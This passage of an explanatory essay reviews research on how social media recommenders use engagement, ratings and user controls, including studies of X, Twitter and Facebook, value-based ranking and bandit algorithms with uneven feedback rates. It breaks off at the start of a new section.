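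The gap between the parties has at least one other plausible explanation. The posts that drew the most reactions across all of X fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A ranking that favoured generally popular posts would therefore suit Democrats less well, even if they never replied to anything. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026), Epstein said the reason for the difference was still unclear.

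The same article quotes Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, who said that the model's prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait". He said X had recently multiplied that prediction by 15 for friends' posts, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. This supports the view that replies were a large part of the problem, but it is an insider's account, not a published experiment.

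### Asking about the posts themselves

In an earlier study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people which posts they wanted rather than inferring this from their abstract values. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets from both feeds mixed together in random order. They judged each tweet's tone, reported how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

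Compared with the chronological feed, Twitter's ranking selected tweets whose authors seemed angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings typically vary. The selected tweets also expressed more hostility towards a political out-group, by 0.24 SD. After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents. The pattern was similar when GPT-4 rated the tweets' tone and politics instead.

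Overall, though, people rated tweets from the engagement-based feed slightly higher than chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, and the tweets made them feel a little happier as well as angrier. The ranking did worse than recency only for political tweets, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement-based feed. That extra time went with tweets people said they wanted slightly more, except for political tweets, which they wanted less.

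Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on people's answers. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and fewer tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without giving readers more content from their own side.

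Earlier research on Facebook defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group. Milli and colleagues found that it increased people's exposure to their own political side, and they suggest that favouring that side may be partly a considered preference. This complicates the two-minds account, in which divisive content appeals mainly to impulse. If they are right, users of a platform that followed their considered wishes could still hear mostly from people who agree with them.

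The simulation drew on a limited set of tweets. Twitter's ranking had selected half of them, and civil posts from opponents may have been scarce. The simulation also shows what a different feed would contain, but not how people would use it or how they would feel after a month. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The chronological feed also depended partly on the ranking, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

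### Interviews about news feeds

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to explain why what they do differs from what they want. Participants first spent a minute with a mock feed of eight posts, reacting as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but did not react to such posts significantly more often.

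These numbers are weak evidence of how common the gap is, because the researchers deliberately excluded people who did not show one. Only four people were excluded this way, while 34 passed, but the test was easy to pass. Participants qualified if they reacted to a low-quality post in the mock feed and then gave that kind of post no more than one coin. Someone who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give six of them one coin each, so they could qualify with hardly any preference among the posts.

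The interviews are more informative about why people react to things they don't endorse. One participant had liked a conspiracy theory post and then received a flood of similar ones. Others thought that the most opinionated users react most often and so have too much influence over what everyone sees. (Participants were speculating about how feeds work, though the 2023 Twitter formula suggests that some of them were not far off.)

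Each participant also built a feed for one of three imaginary users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. These feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than a random selection did. Most participants wanted accurate posts from a range of viewpoints, and their feeds had about as much political variety as the engagement ranking. This seems to contradict the simulation by Milli and colleagues, but they asked people what they wanted to see, whereas these participants chose what someone else ought to see, and it is easier to recommend a balanced feed to others than to choose one for oneself.

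Two participants wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but did not know which sources were reliable, and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. Their choices diverged from their stated values because they lacked information, not because they gave in to temptation. A platform could not learn this from their choices alone.

### Paying to be stopped

A sceptic may trust what people do more than their survey answers, and a self-control experiment by Allcott and colleagues found that people's actions conflicted with each other. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The researchers gave a random group the option of setting daily time limits, which took effect the next day and which users could not usually override. Although using the tool was optional and unpaid, 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end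 of the experiment. The group's use of social media, YouTube and web browsers fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool.

Separately, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while they were being paid. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower in the three after that, which suggests that part of people's use is habit.

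The estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use comes from an economic model that combines these results. That is 48 minutes a day on average. It is more than twice the reduction from the limits because, in the model, each lapse also strengthens the habit. Allcott and colleagues later reported that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

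This is stronger evidence than a survey would be that people sometimes use these services against their own wishes. It is weaker evidence against recommenders, since a web browser does not rank anything and people may overuse Facebook because of messages from friends. The experiment also began early in the pandemic, with volunteers, and its surveys guided them through choosing limits. The economists expect that the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

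### Leaving social media

If much of people's use is unwanted, cutting down should make them better off. In the same experiment, participants paid to reduce their use scored 0.09 SD higher on an index of well-being. Most of the improvement was in concentration and avoiding distraction, with no statistically clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. In an earlier experiment by some of the same economists, leaving Facebook for four weeks also improved well-being by 0.09 SD.

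A much larger test found smaller effects. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with researchers at Meta to recruit 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They paid about a quarter of them to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest to do so for one week. At the end, the six-week Facebook group scored 0.060 SD better than the one-week group on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and the six-week Instagram group scored 0.041 SD better. The Facebook improvement would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

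People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment therefore mainly compared one app with others, many of which presumably have their own recommenders. We can learn little from it about the effect of going without recommendations.

Pooled results from smaller trials look more favourable to leaving social media. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combines ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants and finds an improvement in depressive symptoms of about 0.25 SD after adjusting for publication bias. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* covers 35 experiments and finds improvements of 0.22 SD in depression and 0.36 SD in well-being, with large differences between studies.

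The discrepancy has several possible explanations. Most of the 35 experiments recruited college-age people and compared them with people who had not restricted their use at all, whereas the control group in the large experiment also left the platform for a week. Participants in any such trial know what they have given up and may expect to feel better. The 35 experiments had 7,160 participants in total, far fewer than the Facebook trial alone, and small trials are more likely to produce large effects by chance. Nearly all this evidence covers a few weeks of abstention. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned field experiment that would reach beyond the United States and Western Europe, where most earlier research took place.

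### Whether stated values are a better guide

When people answer a survey, they may describe the person they would like to be. Someone who asks for long articles about public policy and then watches football clips may prefer football. In that case, engagement would reflect their preferences more accurately, and they would find a feed based on the survey dull.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on actual preferences, and they enjoyed them more. But with the recommendations based on ideal preferences, they felt better off, thought their time was better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. People apparently mean the ideals they report, but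 a platform would still have to decide how much enjoyment to give up for them, and it can't determine that from clicks or survey answers.

The value survey on X is harder to interpret. A person who believes in tolerance may reply to an intolerant post because of that belief, and may be glad the next day to have done so. Epstein and colleagues would count the reply as misaligned because the post conflicts with the person's values. X would still be wrong to infer that the person wanted to see more such posts, but it would be misunderstanding a deliberate act that involved no weakness of will.

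### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

None of these studies examined a platform that was trying to maximise its users' welfare, so they cannot show what would happen on one. Facebook came closer than most to announcing such an aim in January 2018, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that product teams would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He cited research finding that connecting with other people improves well-being, while passively reading articles or watching videos may not.

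Facebook's new ranking favoured posts that drew comments and reactions, because a ranking system cannot observe whether an interaction is meaningful. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the effect on BuzzFeed, whose chief executive complained to Facebook that autumn. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people supposedly say received 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Facebook's measure counted these arguments as meaningful interaction, while BuzzFeed's pieces on animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience.

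Facebook's own researchers reportedly reached a similar conclusion. According to Columbia Journalism Review, internal memos obtained by the Wall Street Journal described the News Feed as becoming "an angrier place" and warned of unhealthy side effects on political and news content. These press accounts of selected documents do not establish how much of the anger the new ranking caused.

Expecting critical coverage, Facebook wrote in a memo that polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before social media existed, and had fallen in some countries where social media use is high. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but it does not address the narrower criticism that comments were a poor measure of whether people had benefited from an interaction.

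A less charitable reading is that Facebook was worried about falling engagement and cited well-being as a more presentable reason for trying to revive it. WBGO (2018) reported that time spent on Facebook had already declined in 2017. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that time spent interacting in the News Feed was more profitable than time spent passively.

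However, Zuckerberg expected the new ranking to reduce the time people spent on the service. Nieman Lab quotes a statement in which he said the company's changes had cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day, so Facebook had caused at least some of the decline itself. It was clearly not trying to keep every minute of use, but it might have accepted less time in exchange for more comments and revenue per minute. Zuckerberg saw no conflict between the two motives, and predicted in the same statement that meaningful connections would strengthen both the community and the business.

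## Asking users what they want and letting them steer

If comments and viewing time are poor evidence of what people want, a well-meaning platform can ask users to rate what they have seen, or give them controls to say what they want next. Brown argues that a recommender could hardly avoid asking if it were to serve people's second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. For example, someone may want to click on a headline about how a forgotten film star looks now, but also wish they didn't want to. The click is evidence of only the first desire. But ratings and settings are also behaviour, and they can mislead in different ways.

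### Separating enrichment from temptation

*Recommendation and Temptation* shows how a platform could learn more by combining ratings with choices. For a given user, each item has an enrichment value, u, which stands for whatever the user genuinely wants to get from it, and a temptation value, v, which is its immediate pull. People pick the item with the highest choice score, but when they rate it afterwards, the rating depends on a feedback score that weights the same two values differently:

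choice score = λ_C u + (1 − λ_C) v

feedback score = λ_F u + (1 − λ_F) v

Both weights lie between 0 and 1. The central assumption is that λ_F is larger than λ_C, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. Temptation can still affect ratings, as long as it affects them less than it affects choices.

Suppose λ_C is 0.25 and λ_F is 0.75, which are typical values in the paper's simulations. A film with a choice score of 3.5 and a feedback score of 6.5 must have an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, since no other pair of values produces both scores. If the two weights were equal, the rating would only give the same information as the choice. A real platform doesn't know the weights, so it has to estimate them along with everything else. This requires a record of what it offered, what the user chose, when they left for something else, and how they rated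 what they consumed. The platform also needs a rough idea of how enriching the user's alternatives are, which the paper suggests getting from short surveys.

The alternatives matter because a recommendation does no good if the user ignores it. One of the researchers ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. The paper proves that a fully informed platform should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, including what the user will get from the alternative if they turn the item down. The platform may still be unsure which alternative is available at that moment. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

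| Recommendation | Enrichment | Chance the user picks it | Expected enrichment if the alternative is worth 1 | Expected enrichment if the alternative is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 10% | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 60% | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Cat video | 2 | 90% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Nothing | – | – | 1 | 6 |

The platform should offer the science show if the user would otherwise be gambling online, and the lecture if they would otherwise be revising for an exam, because the lecture will probably make them go back to revising. The cat video does the most harm when the user would otherwise be revising, but it is slightly better than the lecture when they would otherwise be gambling, because it keeps them from doing so.

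The same pattern appeared in simulations with 1,000 artificial users. When the alternatives were poor, recommending by clicks gave users more enrichment than recommending by ratings. The paper's method did better than both, even when it estimated the values from data.

A further test used MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens records what people rated but not what they had to choose from, so the researchers simulated the missing choices. They then fitted their model to the result and treated the fitted model as a true description of how users behave. Their method did best again, but because the test assumed the model was correct, it provides little evidence about whether real ratings and choices differ in the way the method requires. The model also suits Netflix, where people choose from a menu, better than it suits X, where showing someone a post nearly guarantees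 that they will read it.

### Training the algorithm by holding back

Users can also steer a recommender without being asked what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* models a user who knows that the algorithm is learning from them and turns down tempting content in order to see less of it. The algorithm maximises engagement, which might be the goal of a profit-seeking company or of a well-meaning platform that mistakes engagement for satisfaction. The user's reflective system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive system 1 decides for how long.

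In one of the paper's examples, someone at work wants calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Call the value of a calm recommendation r(b) and the value of the singer r(a), where r(b) is larger. The singer holds everyone's attention for longer, so the algorithm recommends the singer unless it has reason not to. A listener who always accepts gets r(a) every time. One who refuses gets nothing from the first recommendation, but the refusal shows the algorithm what kind of listener they are, and it recommends calm music from then on. If the listener values each recommendation at γ times the one before it, refusing is worthwhile when:

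γ r(b)/(1 − γ) > r(a)/(1 − γ), which simplifies to γ > r(a)/r(b)

The paper expresses this as a condition on the user's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead they take into account:

1/(1 − γ) > r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the listener has to look more than five recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 9.5, they have to look more than 20 ahead, although they also have less to gain. In the first case, the listener loses 8 by steering, because they give up one recommendation they would have enjoyed. A listener too short-sighted to accept this loses 2 on every recommendation for as long as they keep listening.

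Not all users have to steer the algorithm themselves. If enough people want calm music and are known to refuse the singer, the algorithm will start with calm music. People with unusual wishes still have to steer it, because its first guess suits the majority.

A "not interested" button can reduce the burden. Suppose the singer holds attention twice as long as calm music, and the effort of pressing the button lowers the listener's payoff by 1. The required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5, or to 3 if pressing the button takes no effort. The listener no longer has to refuse every song by the singer to show what they prefer. They can press the button and still accept almost half of those recommendations, so they lose less while the algorithm learns.

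Real users have a harder task than users in the model, who know exactly what each kind of content is worth to them. The model's algorithm also has accurate information about how each type of user behaves, and System 2 controls the decision to engage. A real user who can't resist the first song can't send the signal by refusing it.

### Likes as instructions

Experimental evidence suggests that people try to train recommenders. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people who used it for two five-minute sessions. They told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes,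 told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third group no information. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone.

Participants who thought the algorithm relied mostly on likes gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 6.4 among those who thought it relied mostly on listening time. Expecting recommendations also led participants to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip three more songs within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to tell the algorithm more about their tastes.

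Participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. However, those told that listening time mattered gave fewer likes than the group told nothing, though nobody had mentioned likes to them. If participants were planning ahead carefully, those who expected recommendations should have responded more strongly to what they had heard about the algorithm, but they did not. The study also took place in a laboratory, with a few minutes of listening. But nearly half the participants reported similar tactics on real services, such as ignoring things they liked to avoid getting too many of them, or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

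When users try to steer their recommendations, their behaviour becomes harder to interpret, because the same person with the same tastes will act differently depending on how they think the algorithm works. Someone who enjoys a "guilty pleasure" song may skip it to avoid being flooded with similar ones. The platform wrongly records that they dislike the song, although the record correctly reflects what they want to hear in future. If the platform could tell that they skipped the song to steer its recommendations, the skip would be better evidence of a considered preference than an ordinary skip. But this is hard to tell from the skip alone, since another listener may skip the same song because they hate it.

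Old data may also stop predicting users' behavior well after a platform changes its algorithm. Suppose people have learned not to reply to hateful posts because replies bring more of them. If the platform announces that replies no longer count for much, some of these people may start replying again, and a model trained on their earlier restraint will predict their behavior poorly. Ratings chosen to influence future recommendations would also be a problem for the method in *Recommendation and Temptation*, which treats a rating as a report on the item a person has just consumed.

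### Coordinating to change other people's feeds

Some people also try to influence what others see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to do this. For instance, readers on TikTok have organised to boost books by marginalised authors whom they believe the algorithm suppresses.

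The paper models a recommender that predicts each person's tastes partly from other people's. The recommender starts with a table of users and items, keeps the strongest patterns, and discards the weaker ones as if they were noise. If most users like popular items and a small group likes niche ones, it may discard the small group's tastes and show them popular items they don't much want. This can happen even when the recommender's only goal is to give each user their favourite item.

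Now suppose that some majority users agree to rate a niche item above their true opinion of it. If they raise their ratings enough, the pattern becomes strong enough for the recommender to keep, and members of the minority start to receive what they like. If they raise them too much, the recommender treats them as members of the minority and their own recommendations get worse. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, ratings between these limits help some users without making anyone's recommendations worse. A platform that aims for accuracy also benefits from this misrepresentation.

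Fedorova and colleagues also trained a recommender on data from the book site Goodreads and simulated such a campaign. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved substantially, with very little effect on overall accuracy. But the simulated campaign recruited 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books, and few real campaigns could recruit that large a share. Coordinated ratings can also do harm, for example when bots or organised groups leave negative reviews to make an item less likely to be recommended.

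### Ranking posts by chosen values

A platform could let users set the ranking rules instead of leaving them to send hints. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tests a system that does this with the 19 basic human values from Schwartz's list. The language model GPT-4o scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by the weighted total. Suppose someone sets caring at 1, achievement at 0.5 and wealth at −1. A post about a colleague's charity run that scores 4 for caring and 4 for achievement gets 6. A post about a friend's new sports car that scores 4 for achievement and 6 for wealth gets −4.

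In the first experiment, 141 X users in the United States completed a questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of unlabelled feeds made from posts that X had selected for them. One feed kept X's order, while the other ranked the posts by a value the participant held strongly. Participants identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The rate varied by value. It was 90% for caring but only 47% for avoiding upsetting others, the lowest of any value.

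In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their own feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who moved more than one. Moving more than two made no further significant difference. Some participants with all 19 sliders found the choice overwhelming, while others with only a few disliked having to leave out values they cared about.

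The 47 people who could move every slider chose weights that had an average correlation of 0.39 with their questionnaire answers, so people's values are a loose guide to what they want in a feed. The order of their new feeds had almost no correlation with X's order. This shows that the sliders changed the order a great deal, but not that they improved it, because a random shuffle would also have had almost no correlation.

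Neither experiment measured whether people were better off. People can recognise a feed without enjoying it or being glad the next day that they read it. Each participant used the system in a single session, and the system could only rearrange posts that X's ranking had already selected. The researchers say a longer study is needed to find out whether people would choose such a feed over the usual one.

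They also warn that people might use the sliders to shut out values they dislike. The simulation by Milli and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference left people with fewer posts from political opponents, suggests the concern is realistic. The paper proposes limiting how far anyone can move a value from its normal prominence, or looking for posts that express opposing values but appeal to people on both sides. Either would make the feed more varied by overriding part of what the user asked for, so the platform would again have to decide when it knows better than its users.

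### The controls platforms offered in 2026

By late 2026, large platforms were offering simpler versions of these controls. Instagram shows users a list of topics it predicts they like and lets them edit it. According to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, the company began testing this for its short videos in October 2025 and later extended it to the Explore page and then the main feed. Users can also list topics they want to see less of, though Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* notes that they cannot ask for fewer ads.

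On 13 October 2026, Facebook went further by accepting requests in plain language. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that people can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. Typing "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos" is easier than finding the right combination of settings, and the platform no longer has to guess the request from clicks.

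A platform that lets users say what they want still has to decide what to do when their behaviour conflicts with their request. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, observes that Meta combines written instructions with its existing signals, so a request may gradually lose its force. Suppose that asking for fewer disaster videos lowers the score of each one by 0.2. An earthquake then strikes, and the user watches the coverage for three evenings, which raises each score by 0.3. Disaster videos now rank higher than they did before the request. The user cannot easily tell whether the platform is ignoring the request or giving more weight to their behaviour.

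Always letting a user's instruction override their behaviour has drawbacks too. Someone who asks for no more football after a bad season may be pleased to see it again a year later. If they start watching matches, they may have changed their mind or may be giving in to a habit they wanted to break, and the viewing data could look the same either way. Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately cancels it, while a softer request to "show less" could adapt to behaviour. In the two-minds model, this would mean that only system 2 could reverse a firm decision made by system 2.

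Platforms would still need to interpret firm instructions carefully. A user who excludes disasters may not intend to miss a flood warning from the local paper. Trattner suggests that platforms explain how they interpreted a request and let the user correct the interpretation, and that regulators test whether an excluded topic comes back early.

Threads, Meta's text-based network, avoids some of the difficulty by letting requests expire. At launch, requests to its "Dear Algo" feature lasted three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. That may be about right for following a tournament, but someone trying to avoid dieting videos would have to repeat the request about 120 times a year.

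European law does not specify how long platforms must follow a user's instruction. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer an option that does not use profiling. As Trattner notes, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend feedback controls with lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

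### What asking leaves out

Most of these methods depend on people taking the trouble to use them. Brown acknowledges that users often don't want to express their preferences, citing Stray and colleagues, who found that many see no value in the controls they already have. Brown adds that this evidence comes from existing buttons such as "see fewer posts like this", so people might be more willing to talk to a conversational recommender. Even then, some will never open the settings, and what they see will depend on the platform's defaults.

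Low response rates can also mislead a platform about the users who don't reply. Imagine that it asks 1,000 people whether they want more political posts. Only 50 reply, most of them keen followers of the news, and 40 say yes. If 30% of the others would have said yes, about 33% of the whole group want more political posts, but the survey result is 80%. The platform can try to correct for this by predicting the missing answers from people's behaviour, but it then has to interpret that behaviour, which the survey was meant to avoid.

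People may not know what to ask for. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist it called "sapphic". She probably would not have requested that playlist. A recommender that gave her only what she asked for might have respected all her existing second-order desires and still kept her from discovering a new one.

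Brown proposes controls that also tell people about themselves. A platform might tell a user that they often engage with content popular among a certain group, and ask whether they would like more of it. This could help someone like House, but asking may also create a desire for that content.

Explaining recommendations to users could also mislead them if the platform is vague about its reasons. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women, mainly because of the part of London she lives in. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and distances herself from her family. Telling her that "users like you" enjoyed the posts would only confirm her mistake, so the platform would have to tell her that "like you" meant living nearby.

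## When some content produces more feedback than other content

Some posts draw reactions much more often than others that people value just as highly. A heated political post collects comments and shares, while someone may finish a clear explanation of how vaccines work and close the app without reacting. This difference can mislead a platform, much as a survey does when the people who answer it differ from those who don't. Dai and colleagues examine how it affects a recommender whose objective is the user's utility itself.

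In the model, the platform always interprets reactions correctly, but reactions to some items take longer to arrive than reactions to others. How the platform handles these delays affects what people see.

### Learning by trying things out

The model is a version of the multi-armed bandit, a standard way of analysing repeated choices under uncertainty. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay out differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes an algorithm that has a fixed set of options, called arms, and picks one in each round. In the basic version, the algorithm observes only the reward from the arm it picked. A news website that shows each visitor one headline has the same limitation, because it has no data on whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one.

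An algorithm that always repeats what has worked so far may never find something better, while one that keeps experimenting wastes rounds on poor options. Researchers call this the exploration-exploitation trade-off. They first studied it with medical trials in mind, where learning which drug is better means giving some patients the worse one.

For a recommender, each arm is an item of content, and picking an arm means showing that item to the user. Each showing has a loss, which is lower the more the user gets from the item. Regret measures how much worse the algorithm does than if it had known the best item from the start:

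regret = expected total loss of the items shown − expected total loss of the best single item

If the best item has an average loss of 0.3 and another has 0.5, each showing of the other item adds 0.2 to regret, so 1,000 showings add 200. A no-regret algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round approaches zero even though total regret can keep growing. The platform in the model tries to minimise regret, and in that sense its target is aligned with the user's utility.

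### Adding feedback rates

In the basic bandit model, the algorithm learns the loss after every round. Dai and colleagues instead give each item i a feedback rate fᵢ, the probability that showing it produces a reaction. At a rate of 0.1, the platform learns the loss from about one showing in ten. The user gets just as much from the other nine, but the platform learns nothing from them. It treats silence as missing information and does not count it against the item.

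An item's feedback rate is separate from its quality. People may retweet a controversial post because they agree with it or because they hate it, and they may ignore a post because it is dull or because it taught them something and left them nothing to add. Presentation also affects feedback. Dai and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which clicks depended on an item's position on the page, and other research in which advertisements with images drew more engagement than text alone.

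They follow two quantities for each item: the expected number of times the platform shows it, and the expected number of reactions the platform observes. (Their names for these are the arm pull count and the feedback observation count.) The two have a simple relationship:

reactions = feedback rate × showings

Comparing two versions of the same platform that differ only in one item's feedback rate isolates the effect of that rate. If a higher rate never leads to fewer showings of the item, the algorithm has positive monotonicity in showings. If it never leads to more, the monotonicity is negative. If it makes no difference, the algorithm is balanced. The same definitions apply to the number of reactions the item receives.

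### Three ways to handle the wait

Dai and colleagues start with any bandit algorithm designed for settings where every showing produces a reaction, and add a procedure between this base algorithm and the user. When the base algorithm picks an item, the procedure shows it for a block of consecutive rounds, then gives the base algorithm one observed loss, as if only one round had passed. The paper presents three such procedures, which differ mainly in block length.

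The simplest uses equal blocks for every item. Each block lasts 3 ln T / f\* rounds, rounded up, where T is the total number of rounds and f\* is a number no higher than the lowest feedback rate. Blocks of this length are very likely to contain at least one reaction. The chance that a given block contains none is at most 1/T³, and the chance that this happens in any block is at most 1/T². The procedure passes one of the observed losses, chosen at random, to the base algorithm and discards the rest. If R(T) is the most regret the base algorithm would have over T rounds with full feedback, then:

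regret with equal blocks ≤ (3 ln T / f\*) × R(T f\* / (3 ln T))

The base algorithm makes fewer decisions, and each one applies to a whole block. Since blocks are the same length for every item, an item's feedback rate has almost no effect on how often the platform shows it, with an expected difference of at most 1/T showings. The number of reactions still rises with the feedback rate.

Another procedure repeats the item until the user reacts, then lets the base algorithm choose again. An item with feedback rate f needs 1/f showings per reaction on average, so a higher rate means the same number of showings or fewer. The number of reactions stays the same or rises, because shorter waits leave time for more decisions. The regret bound is simpler:

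regret when repeating until a reaction ≤ R(T) / (lowest feedback rate)

The remaining procedure uses blocks that grow with the feedback rate. Each lasts (3 ln T / f\*) × (1 + fᵢ) rounds, rounded up, so items that draw more reactions get longer blocks. Showings and reactions then both rise with the feedback rate, apart from a possible difference of about 1/T. Because no block is more than about twice as long as an equal block, the bound on regret only doubles:

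regret with growing blocks ≤ (6 ln T / f\*) × R(T f\* / (3 ln T))

This procedure requires the designer to know every feedback rate in advance. A company would have no obvious reason to choose it, but it proves that a platform can learn what users like almost as well as possible in the long run and still favour whatever provokes them to react. The guarantees for growing blocks and for repeating until a reaction hold when each item's losses come from a fixed distribution. Equal blocks also work when losses change arbitrarily over time.

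### An inferior item at two feedback rates

One base algorithm that suits this purpose works by elimination. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a version that tries every option a number of times, drops those that are clearly performing poorly, tries the rest four times as often, and repeats.

Suppose rejecting a particular inferior item takes 100 observed losses, the platform runs for a million rounds, and the lowest feedback rate is 0.1. An equal block then lasts 415 rounds. The table shows what happens to the item if its own feedback rate is 0.1 or 0.5.

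| Procedure | Showings at 0.1 | Showings at 0.5 | Reactions at 0.1 | Reactions at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat until a reaction | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal blocks | 41,500 | 41,500 | 4,150 | 20,750 |
| Growing blocks | 45,600 | 62,200 | 4,560 | 31,100 |

Repeating until a reaction shows the item five times as often when people rarely react to it. Growing blocks do the reverse and give it about 36% more showings each time the base algorithm selects it. The user's opinion of the item is the same in every cell. (The figure of 100 is only for convenience. In the paper's own elimination method, the first pass alone would collect about 440 reactions per item over a million rounds.)

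All of these procedures are no-regret if the base algorithm's regret grows slowly enough, as it does for standard methods. A designer who checked only whether average regret approaches zero would therefore approve of any of them and miss large differences in total regret. If each showing of the inferior item adds 0.2 to regret, then at a feedback rate of 0.1, repeating until a reaction gives a total regret of 200, while equal blocks give 8,300. Most of the difference comes from discarding reactions, since the equal blocks in the table collect 4,150 of them at that rate and use 100. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that many of their algorithms discard information, and they leave open whether a designer could keep some control over exposure without discarding so much.

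### Why reactions cannot be balanced for every item

In the first row of the table, the number of reactions is the same at both feedback rates. Dai and colleagues prove that this holds, to within 1/T, when elimination repeats each inferior item until it gets a reaction and the run is long enough. A no-regret algorithm cannot keep the number of reactions the same for every item.

The best item is the exception, because a low-regret algorithm has to show it in nearly every round, whatever its feedback rate. Over a million rounds, it will therefore get close to 100,000 reactions if its feedback rate is 0.1 and close to 500,000 if the rate is 0.5. For any two feedback rates, there is a case in which, over a long enough run, the higher rate produces at least 90% of the difference calculated this way, which is 400,000 reactions in this example (Proposition 2.2). An algorithm could avoid the difference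 only by showing the best item much less often, and it would then no longer be no-regret.

If the content a user likes best also provokes many replies, a recommender that serves the user well will generate many replies. This is a problem for anyone worried about incendiary content. To prevent it, the designer would have to change what the recommender optimizes for, because a different learning algorithm would not help.

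### Who and what draws reactions

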